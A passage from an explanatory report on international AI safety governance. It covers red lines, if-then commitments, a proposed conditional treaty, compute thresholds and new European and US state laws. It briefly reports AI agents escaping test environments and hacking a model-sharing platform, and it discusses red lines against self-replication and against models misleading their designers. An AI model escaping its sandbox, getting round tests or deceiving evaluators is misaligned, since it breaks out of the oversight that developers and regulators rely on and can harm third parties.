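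Belfield's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities. Its safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and became extensive later. Critics object that states do not agree about the danger of AI as they did about the nuclear danger, and that software is much harder to inspect than uranium. Belfield replies that capability evaluations will supply evidence about the danger, and that training a frontier model requires enormous data centres, which inspectors can find. He concedes that the second reply would be much weaker if better algorithms let developers use less computing power. DeepSeek's cheap models, which appeared a few months later, gave some reason to worry about this.

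He also wanted a permanent secretariat. Each host government handed over to the next after its summit, so nobody was responsible for following up on what participants had promised. A secretariat could continue the work between summits and check whether companies were keeping their commitments.

The recommendations in CFG's *AI risk thresholds* were more immediate. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, asked governments to do four things in Paris:

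1. Agree that the world needs standard thresholds for advanced AI.
2. Adopt interim thresholds and improve them over time.
3. Agree on what terms such as "frontier AI" and "evaluation" mean.
4. Commit to creating national regulators by the end of 2025 to apply the international standards.

The interim thresholds would combine a limit on training compute with a few capabilities described in words, such as helping someone synthesise a biological agent, self-replication, and a model's ability to improve its own code. Specialists would turn these into measurable tests where they could. CFG pointed out that regulators in radiology and food safety already rely on expert consensus when experimental data is scarce. Karnofsky, writing at about the same time, thought it was probably too early for governments to prescribe particular commitments, whereas CFG considered imperfect thresholds safer than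 none. Their positions are still similar in that CFG wanted governments to begin with rough descriptions and revise them later, much as Karnofsky expected companies to do.

### What happened in Paris and New Delhi

Governments adopted no thresholds at the Paris summit in February 2025. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and divided its programme into five subjects. Safety and security shared one of them, and the others included jobs, culture and AI for the public good. The final statement praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, but it did not take up the ministers' plan. About sixty countries signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain refused, though both had signed in Seoul.

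The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. The American objection was nearly the opposite. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. The Biden administration, which had signed in Seoul, had left office three weeks earlier.

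Some of the other work did go ahead. Bengio and a large group of experts published the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* shortly before the Paris summit, as the ministers had hoped. The AI safety institutes formed a network, which first met in November 2024, and some of them began testing models together. These activities were politically easier because they did not require anyone to stop anything, and they could help governments set thresholds later.

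India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and made access to AI its main theme. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the delegates that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries" (UN India, 2026). The summit's declaration was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and it set no thresholds for severe risk either. The companies made new voluntary promises to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

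No government seems to have formally withdrawn the Seoul promise or explained why it lapsed. The change of government in Washington probably explains much of this, since most of the companies were American and thresholds agreed without the United States would not have covered most of the models. The lack of a secretariat must also have made the promise easier to forget. The ministers had set themselves a deadline of about nine months, and the host of the next summit had other priorities.

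### The scientists' dialogues

Two months before Seoul, a group of Chinese and Western scientists had already agreed on a list of things that AI systems should never do. They met in Beijing in March 2024 as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and their number included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* has five red lines:

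- No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- No system should take actions to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

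The fifth red line protects the tests on which the others depend. The scientists put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line, for example through rigorous testing or mathematical proof. The critics of responsible scaling had called for this rule in 2023.

The scientists came closer to the if-then approach when they met in Venice that September. They proposed early-warning thresholds, set at levels of capability that suggest a model may be near a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, while the developer of a model above it would have to give its national authorities a high degree of assurance. The threshold is thus the trigger, and providing assurance is the obligation. The scientists said this would build on the companies' responsible scaling policies and make them consistent. They also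 wanted an international body to ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration and tripwires.

At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese and Western scientists asked governments for red lines that others could verify. They wanted the red lines to concern what AI systems do, considering both what a system can do and what it tends to do. This distinction matters for testing because a model might be able to deceive its developers but almost never do so. The signatories of all these statements spoke only for themselves. Still, it is encouraging that the scientists agreed on what to prohibit, even though their governments could not agree in Seoul on a promise to discuss it.

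### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The scientists' idea reached a larger audience in September 2025, when two civil society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly. The *Global Call* urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have since signed it.

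The signatories include fifteen winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, and eleven former heads of state and ministers. Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, signed, as did Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. Several people at the AI companies also signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, appears to be the only one of the sixteen Seoul companies to have signed as an organisation.

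The organisers do not endorse any particular red lines, leaving that choice to scientists and diplomats, but they offer examples. Some concern how people use AI. Governments could forbid anyone to hand nuclear launch decisions to an AI system, to use autonomous weapons that kill without meaningful human control, or to use AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Other examples are bans on AI that conceals from users that it is not human, on sexual images of children and manipulative contact with them, and on large-scale political manipulation by models more persuasive than human experts.

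The other examples concern what the systems themselves can do. They include the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, the deployment of systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, and self-replication or major self-improvement without human authorisation. The last example would prohibit developing any system that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it.

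To enforce the red lines, the organisers imagine a treaty that countries write into domestic law, with national regulators to license advanced systems and an international body to verify compliance. They point to the nuclear and biological weapons treaties, which rival powers concluded during the Cold War, and to the 1997 ban on landmines, which smaller countries agreed without the largest military powers. The landmine treaty is a doubtful precedent for frontier AI, because an AI treaty would not restrain the few countries where companies build the most capable models unless those countries joined.

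The organisers' plan was also more modest than their deadline. They hoped that governments would endorse initial red lines in New Delhi and define them more precisely at a UN meeting in July 2026. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would start them. Even if every step had succeeded, 2026 would have ended with the start of treaty talks rather than a working agreement.

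### When a red line is an if-then commitment

The organisers define a red line as marking something "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". An if-then commitment, by contrast, permits the dangerous capability as long as adequate safeguards are in place. In METR's and Karnofsky's weapons examples, a company could keep the model in service if it could prevent misuse and theft. A red line on the capability itself would require the company not to build the model, or to remove the dangerous knowledge from it.

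Several of the proposed red lines are conditional, however. The red line on self-replication applies only "without explicit human authorization", so authorisation works as a safeguard. The one on cyberattacks prohibits only uncontrolled release. The one on weapons prohibits deploying a system that facilitates their development, and a developer could argue that a model which reliably refuses to help does not facilitate it. In each case, a developer that meets the condition may proceed, so the red line is in effect an if-then commitment. As an example of a red line already in operation, the organisers cite OpenAI's promise to halt development of certain models until its safeguards meet a stated standard, which is also an if-then commitment.

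If-then commitments and red lines also have the same practical effect when no adequate safeguard exists, because both forbid the model. If someone then invented a safeguard that worked, or claimed to have done so, a government that wanted the model could argue that an if-then commitment allowed it to go ahead, and other governments would have to judge whether the safeguard was good enough. A red line avoids that dispute, but states would have to give up the capability permanently, including its benefits.

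People have used "thresholds" and "red lines" loosely since Seoul. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, welcomed the companies' thresholds as "red lines" where development would be too dangerous "without adequate mitigation", and Computer Weekly used the term for the ministers' thresholds in its headline, *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. Governments drafting an agreement would have to distinguish the two, because the choice determines whether a state with good safeguards may keep the model.

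A ban on giving an AI system control of nuclear weapons is a red line on use. It applies regardless of how capable the system is, so nobody has to run a capability evaluation, and it binds governments directly. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which suggests that such promises are possible between rivals. This promise was probably easy to make, since neither government is known to have wanted to give that decision to a machine.

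Red lines on behaviour have another weakness, which the scientists in Venice were trying to address. Others may learn of a breach only after a system has acted. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the UN's scientific panel described how OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Whether they crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks depends on how much harm counts as serious. No international body has the authority to decide that, and there is no agreed consequence for crossing the line.

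### How governments answered, and where the deadline stands

Two days after the launch of the Global Call, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He repeated the point a year later, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In the same week, according to the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), President Trump told the General Assembly that his country would oppose any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The organisers of the Global Call list Vance among the leaders who have supported binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with these statements or with his speech in Paris. The United States has been more willing to deal directly with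 China, in talks outside the UN.

UN officials were much more sympathetic, though they did not always use "red line" to mean the same thing. Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities when he opened the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He used the term for human rights and for the principle that people must make the decisions in areas such as justice and policing. Under the separate heading of safety, he asked for "common baselines for frontier systems". The position that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, took in September was closer to the campaign's. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that he asked the governments that host AI companies, and the governments in those companies' supply chains, to agree on common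 limits with independent verification.

Later that month, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which referred to systems that had recently got round testing safeguards. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) put the total a day later at 21 countries and the European Commission, and said they were asking for mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) also listed shared reporting of incidents among the requests. Mandatory testing would go further than anything the ministers promised in Seoul. It would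 show when a model had a dangerous capability, but governments would still have to agree on what to do about it.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) followed on 9 November. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) describes it as a pledge by governments, researchers and large AI companies to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Two weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

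Macron also argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before entering a market. Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate, and this requirement would give them some influence over foreign ones. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados similarly wanted the terms of sale to guarantee that a government could cut off its country's access to a model in an emergency. Either measure could let a country respond to a breach without a world court, although a small country that shut out the best models would bear much of the harm itself.

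Macron and Mottley were speaking at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, where Guterres called on states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks. He wanted it to include common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and independent evaluation of advanced models, but he listed no prohibitions. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked states to develop the framework within a year. That deadline would fall in November 2027, after his term ends in December 2026.

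The Global Call's deadline falls in the same month, and governments have not agreed on red lines. The Paris Call comes closest to the joint statement by willing states that the organisers had hoped for, but its pledge to test and warn falls far short of a verified prohibition. The pledge is closer to what the ministers set out to do in Seoul, but it still does not specify which test results should oblige a government to act.

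## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In November 2024, ten days after Donald Trump won the American presidential election, Otto Barten proposed in Time that governments make an if-then commitment to each other by treaty. Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to inform the public about threats to human survival. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), published the following March, reviews other proposals for international agreements and lists the provisions the Conditional AI Safety Treaty should contain. It does not draft the treaty's articles, but the proposal is still the most direct attempt to turn if-then commitments into a treaty.

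### The original proposal

In a *Science* paper, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked companies to make if-then commitments as a stopgap. Barten started from this proposal but wanted countries to make the commitments. Once AI came "too close to loss of control", the signatories would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders.

He had little faith in alignment, the effort to make AI act on human values. He thought that alignment research was falling behind AI's capabilities, that it was unclear whose values to use, and that one friendly AI would not necessarily stop an unfriendly one. But he thought many people would reject the immediate global pause that the activist group PauseAI wants, since AI does a lot of good and dangerous AI might be a long way off. A conditional promise would place little burden on governments until its condition was met. He still wanted them to sign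 early, because another breakthrough like the transformer (the 2017 design behind today's language models) might lead to human-level AI after only a few months of training. Governments could hardly negotiate a treaty in that time.

The only trigger in this version was a judgment about risk, which Barten left to the AI safety institutes. He did not explain how they would know which training runs to examine. The 2025 paper added a compute threshold to address this. It also expanded the treaty's scope beyond loss of control to include other malfunctions and malicious use, so the treaty would now cover Karnofsky's weapons examples.

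### From the threshold to the pause

The treaty would place a model under oversight if its training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations, called a compute threshold. Scholefield and her co-authors don't propose a number. The institutes would set and revise the threshold and decide which operations count toward it, and they could add other measures. Unlike several rival proposals, the treaty has no exemption for an international laboratory.

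The institutes, or other public bodies, would then test the model repeatedly during development. They would need more access than an ordinary user, who sees only the model's answers. With full access, auditors can examine the model's weights and internal workings, and retrain it to see what it might do without its safeguards. The institutes could also require a *safety case*, a structured argument in which the developer identifies the hazards and presents evidence that the risk stays below a set level.

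Accredited private firms would audit the developer itself, checking its security against theft, how it manages risk and whether its staff take safety seriously. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does something similar at nuclear plants, where its inspectors read documents and interview employees. Scholefield and colleagues think governments could introduce these audits soon, without waiting for better tests of the models.

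If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the states must ensure that its development pauses. Under the proposal, the institutes have the authority to order the pause, but the states are responsible for enforcing it, and their domestic laws would have to support the institutes. When the paper appeared, developers mostly gave the institutes access voluntarily.

The provisions are ambiguous about who bears the burden of proof. In one sentence, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, while in the next, a pause follows if they determine that it does. Barten's article had put the burden on developers, who could build more general systems only if they demonstrated to a regulator that the risk was very low.

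### Why the treaty has two triggers

Officials can measure compute and apply the threshold before training starts. Chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so a government can count them and restrict access to them. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, but this is only an observed pattern, and a large model may be harmless. An agreement that paused every model above a fixed compute threshold would stop a lot of useful work and would not cover dangerous models below it.

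Unacceptable risk is closer than compute to what governments care about, but someone has to judge it, and the judges cannot examine every model in the world. Scholefield and her co-authors therefore use compute as an "initial filter", a phrase from the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler. A developer that crosses the compute threshold must accept scrutiny, but only the institutes' judgment can lead to a pause. Attaching the lighter obligation to the cruder trigger makes sense because a developer wrongly caught by the threshold would face some audits but would not lose its model.

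### Who must sign, and how they would check

The treaty needs the United States and China. Ideally it would cover both public and private developers, and both military and civilian models. This would close the gap ministers left at Seoul, where they limited their own role to commercially or publicly available models. But including military models would also make the treaty much harder to sign, because governments would have to let auditors examine them.

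Scholefield and colleagues group methods of checking compliance into four kinds. They consider customs records and financial intelligence the most feasible, because authorities could use them to track chip shipments. Remote sensing comes next. Satellites and infrared cameras can find data centres, and electricity use gives some idea of how heavily they are being used. Inspectors could also make routine visits or demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may. No member had requested one when the paper appeared, which suggests the right may be awkward to use. The least feasible option is hardware that reports a chip's location or detects unauthorised clusters. It needs more research and might require replacing or modifying chips already in use.

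Companies that rent out computing power would also have to identify their customers and report how much each one used. This would not apply to a developer that trains models in its own data centres, so the other checks would have to cover Google, Meta and any government with its own facilities. Under the proposal, an international body might carry out the inspections to reduce suspicion between states.

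Barten argued that once the most powerful countries had signed, it would be in their interest to check on each other. That is probably true, but they would also have an interest in cheating, since breaches could bring a commercial or military advantage and might be hard to detect. London Futurists discussed this problem in the podcast episode *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten*. The paper offers more ways to detect cheating than the article did, but its provisions include no penalty for it. The authors consider sharing AI's benefits and restricting trade the most promising incentives. Robert Trager and colleagues, for instance, proposed that states that met international standards restrict trade in AI products with states that did not. This could put pressure on a small country, but the United States and China would be much harder to exclude.

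### Where others would set the threshold

The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing a systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump has since revoked, required developers to report models above 10²⁶. Most researchers who propose international agreements want lower thresholds. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest 10²¹, a ten-thousandth of the European threshold.

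Some proposals add higher thresholds, including one above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models and another above which nobody could develop them. The table lists the proposals that Scholefield and her co-authors compare. Miotti and Wasil published their two figures in separate papers.

| Proposal | Restrictions begin | Only a joint laboratory may proceed | Nobody may proceed |
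|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ | – |
| Tolga Bilge | 10²³ | 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | – | – |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵, plus model size and expected capabilities | – | – |
| Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues | – | Above "tolerable" risk | Above "unacceptable" risk, until adequate controls exist |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Institutes decide | – | When institutes find unacceptable risk |

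The lowest and highest starting points differ by a factor of ten thousand, although all the researchers worry about advanced AI. A low threshold is safer if monitoring is cheap and dangerous capabilities might appear in small models, while a high one spares universities and small companies. Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not choose a number, so someone must decide what is tolerable. Their highest threshold is in effect an if-then commitment.

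### How a compute threshold ages

Suppose the institutes set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations because models trained with that much compute have begun to show a dangerous capability. Developers keep finding more efficient ways to train, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could reach the same capability with about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations after one year, and with 10²⁵ ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10²³, after two. The new model would be just as dangerous, but it would escape the audits because it was trained with less than 3 percent of the threshold compute.

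A cluster of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40 percent of its peak speed, would take nearly ten months to perform 10²⁵ operations. It could perform 2.8 × 10²³ in about eight days. Many more organisations could afford the smaller run, and inspectors would have much less time to notice it.

Ho and colleagues got the sixfold figure by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as C = k log F + b, where k measures how much capability increases with extra compute and b measures how good the algorithms are. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family used the same training methods but different amounts of compute. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year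 by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The estimate is very uncertain. Across the three families, the plausible range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year, so after two years the threshold in the example might need to be anywhere from 10²⁵ down to 4 × 10²¹. An older estimate of threefold a year, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adopts, would put it at about 1.1 × 10²⁴. If there is any improvement, a fixed threshold becomes less effective over time. On the central estimate, a developer that stayed just below it could still improve its models at about half the speed of the frontier.

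The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the threshold. Miotti and Wasil propose that states review it at least once a year. Heim and Koessler suggest every couple of months, and a sixfold annual improvement would require a cut of about a quarter over that time. Each cut brings in more developers and data centres, and chips are also getting cheaper by a factor of about 1.3 a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that monitoring must either expand over time or cover a large amount of compute from the start. The treaty deals with the legal difficulty by letting the institutes revise the threshold, but the burden of monitoring would keep growing.

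The institutes would also have to decide which computation counts toward the threshold. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that new laws largely assumed capability came from larger pretraining runs, the first and traditionally the most expensive stage of training. Companies were already getting better results by letting models reason for longer before answering. A threshold that counts only pretraining would miss those gains, but one that also counts the computation used to run the finished model would be harder to apply, because that total is unknown at release.

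On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which would have put them below the reporting threshold in Biden's order. The next day, a pseudonymous LessWrong user wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026) that this was bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. The count reportedly includes the training that follows pretraining, so Anthropic had not simply moved compute to an uncounted stage.

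Vladimir Nesov, another user, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. In Nesov's view, the amount of compute that dangerous capabilities need is what matters for a treaty. Nesov guessed that matching Fable 5.0, one of the company's most capable models, would take about 10²⁶ operations even with the better methods of 2026. If so, a threshold of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ would cover such a model, and the researchers who wanted lower thresholds than governments chose look wiser than they did in 2023. But Kaplan's figure is only an upper bound, and many of the models used considerably less.

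### Can the institutes make the decision?

A compute threshold only selects models for the institutes to examine, however well they maintain it. The outcome then depends on what the institutes consider unacceptable, which the treaty does not define. This is the proposal's main weakness, because two governments could sign the same text with quite different ideas of when they would have to stop.

Barten conceded that the question of how close is too close would remain difficult, but replied that "someone will need to answer it". He thought the institutes were the best candidates because they know how to test models and, as public bodies, are independent of the mostly private developers. It is hard to name a better candidate. But the treaty would require something close to certifying that a system is safe, and the British institute has warned that evaluations cannot currently do that, as Scholefield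 and colleagues acknowledge. In the short term, developers might argue in a safety case that a model is not capable of serious harm. That argument gets weaker as models improve, and the mathematical models or proofs that might replace it are still a long way off.

In Time, Barten suggested limiting each model's risk of loss of control to, for example, 0.002 percent a year, which he described as the standard for nuclear reactors. Nobody could establish such a low figure from experience, because even 95 percent confidence would require about 150,000 years of operation without a loss of control, added up across comparable models. Nuclear engineers can estimate small risks from how often each valve and pump fails and which combinations of failures would cause an accident, but AI researchers have no comparable method. The limit would also apply to each model separately, so a hundred models at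 the limit would have a combined risk of about 0.2 percent a year of a loss of control, which Barten believes could lead to human extinction.

The institutes are not independent of their own governments either. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. China had no official national institute when the paper appeared, although Barten's article had listed one. Instead, five Chinese organisations did similar work between them.

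For security reasons, an institute may be able to examine closely only the models that companies develop in its own country. Institutes elsewhere would have to accept its results. The British and American institutes have tested models together, but they are allies. China would have to accept an American institute's assurance that an American model was safe enough for development to continue, and the provisions do not specify who would settle a disagreement. Governments have usually kept more control than this. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, expert panels assess the evidence but the member states decide whether to tighten the limits. A similar arrangement for AI might attract more signatures, though ordering a pause would take longer.

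### Racing up to the limit

The treaty would also leave companies free to race until the institutes intervened. By then a company might have spent billions of dollars and have a rival close behind, and its government would be under great pressure to let it continue. Anyone who cheated after the intervention would need only a little more progress to reach the dangerous capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, has drafted an agreement that would restrict large training runs from the start.

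Barten's reason for waiting was that an immediate pause would sacrifice AI's benefits and would not win political support. The audits in the 2025 paper would reduce the risk of waiting somewhat, because they begin at the compute threshold and continue during training, so the institutes should see a model approaching the limit. This works if the institutes set the threshold well below the level at which models become dangerous and keep lowering it as training becomes more efficient. But a sudden breakthrough, which Barten gave as a reason to sign early, would also be a problem for the treaty. If a new method could take developers from harmless models to uncontrollable ones in a few months, the institutes might have only one or two chances to notice.

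### The response

Scholefield and colleagues review researchers who doubt that governments will agree to any AI treaty soon. These researchers cite competition between countries, the different approaches of the United States, China and the EU, and slow negotiation and ratification. They would rather build on existing institutions and non-binding agreements. Scholefield and colleagues still prefer a treaty because the risks are severe and cross borders, but they accept that the public and policymakers may first have to see the danger differently. They want companies to report incidents from now on, because people may act only after AI has caused concrete harm.

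No government appears to have responded publicly to the proposal. Barten had hoped that Trump might get China to accept such a treaty, partly because Elon Musk and others close to Trump had expressed concern about AI, but in its first year his administration rejected international control of AI. The sort of incident the authors had in mind arguably occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The European leaders who campaigned for control of frontier models that autumn asked for mandatory testing and shared incident reports, which resemble the early stages of the treaty, but did not propose giving anyone the power to order a pause.

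## How the commitments entered law in Europe, the United States and China

A government can only promise another government what it can make its own companies do, so the domestic rules of late 2026 roughly show what an international agreement could build on. Karnofsky had suggested that governments require companies to publish commitments with certain general features but let them decide the details. Legislators in Europe and three American states did almost exactly that, turning the companies' frameworks into legal duties but mostly leaving each company to decide which capabilities are dangerous and what to do about them. China's binding rules let regulators keep a product off the market, but for reasons that have little to do with dangerous capabilities.

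### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above its compute threshold pose a "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Because these duties are very general, the European Commission appointed independent experts to write a code explaining how to fulfil them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security part of the resulting *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show another way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

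Each signatory writes a framework that divides every systemic risk into tiers defined by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. It may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for tests that understate a capability and safeguards that fail. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again before continuing, and keep the model off the market or withdraw it if necessary.

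This is a complete if-then commitment, although the company sets most of its terms. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose how much risk to accept but must fix their tiers in advance. That makes it harder for a company to decide, once an expensive model is ready, that a capability is less dangerous than it first judged. The company must also justify its tiers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

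The code requires every signatory to set tiers for weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and to adopt a list of security measures or others that achieve the same purpose. Each company decides which attackers its security should stop, but it must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and anyone else it expects to attack. The code therefore does not expressly require protection against foreign intelligence services. For safeguards against misuse, it offers only examples, such as filtering the training data or limiting access to approved users.

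The security duties do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But the exemption also lets a developer anywhere in the world lower Europe's security requirements by publishing the weights of a strong model. An agreement between states with the same exemption would depend heavily on what countries outside the agreement allowed their companies to publish.

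By the time they release a model, companies must give the AI Office a full report on it, including the test results and the reasons for going ahead. If the office thinks a company is acting in good faith, it can accept a short interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. It therefore may not see most of the evidence until the model is on the market, and the code does not require it to approve the release. After a serious incident, the code gives the company between two and 15 days to report, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of model weights, and ten days for a death.

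Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act it can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the company if it refuses. These powers go much further than a duty to publish a policy, but the AI Office has to understand a model well enough to know when to use them. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters called for 100 staff in the office's safety unit. They wrote the chapter for five to fifteen companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years.

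### California, New York and Illinois

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, its successor, took effect in January 2026. A California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 much narrower, with a "very light-touch approach". Legislators also dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030.

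SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these companies must write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects. These include the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and the safeguards they apply as a result.

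The law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. But the law does not require any particular safeguard or specify how capable a model must be before this risk becomes too high, so a company could set its thresholds very high and still comply.

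The duty to follow the framework is the main improvement on the Seoul commitments. If a company breaks its own framework, California's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a precise promise is easier to break. They can also change a promise before it becomes inconvenient, provided they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. SB 53 does not prohibit such changes, and it was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The maximum penalty per violation is also small, at about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties.

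The New York legislature's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, like SB 1047, would have banned the release of unreasonably risky models. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill with California's wording almost verbatim, and legislators negotiated some stronger provisions back in. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what the legislature had passed, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million and a later one $3 million.

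New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator may consider further reporting requirements. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in New York. This requirement is closer to registration than to a licence, because developers only have to provide details such as their addresses, owners and contacts, and pay a share of the office's costs.

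In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its reporting deadline and penalties match New York's. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year later.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company hires an auditor every year. The company and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the company has met its legal duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor does not have to judge whether the company's thresholds are sensible, so a company that followed a weak framework could still pass.

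The rules on access may be the most useful part for an agreement between states. Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the company may make them work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. Foreign inspectors would face the same conflict between access and security. Experience in Illinois could show whether a proper audit is possible under those restrictions, although a company has much less to fear from an auditor it chose than from a rival government.

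### What the states would not hear about

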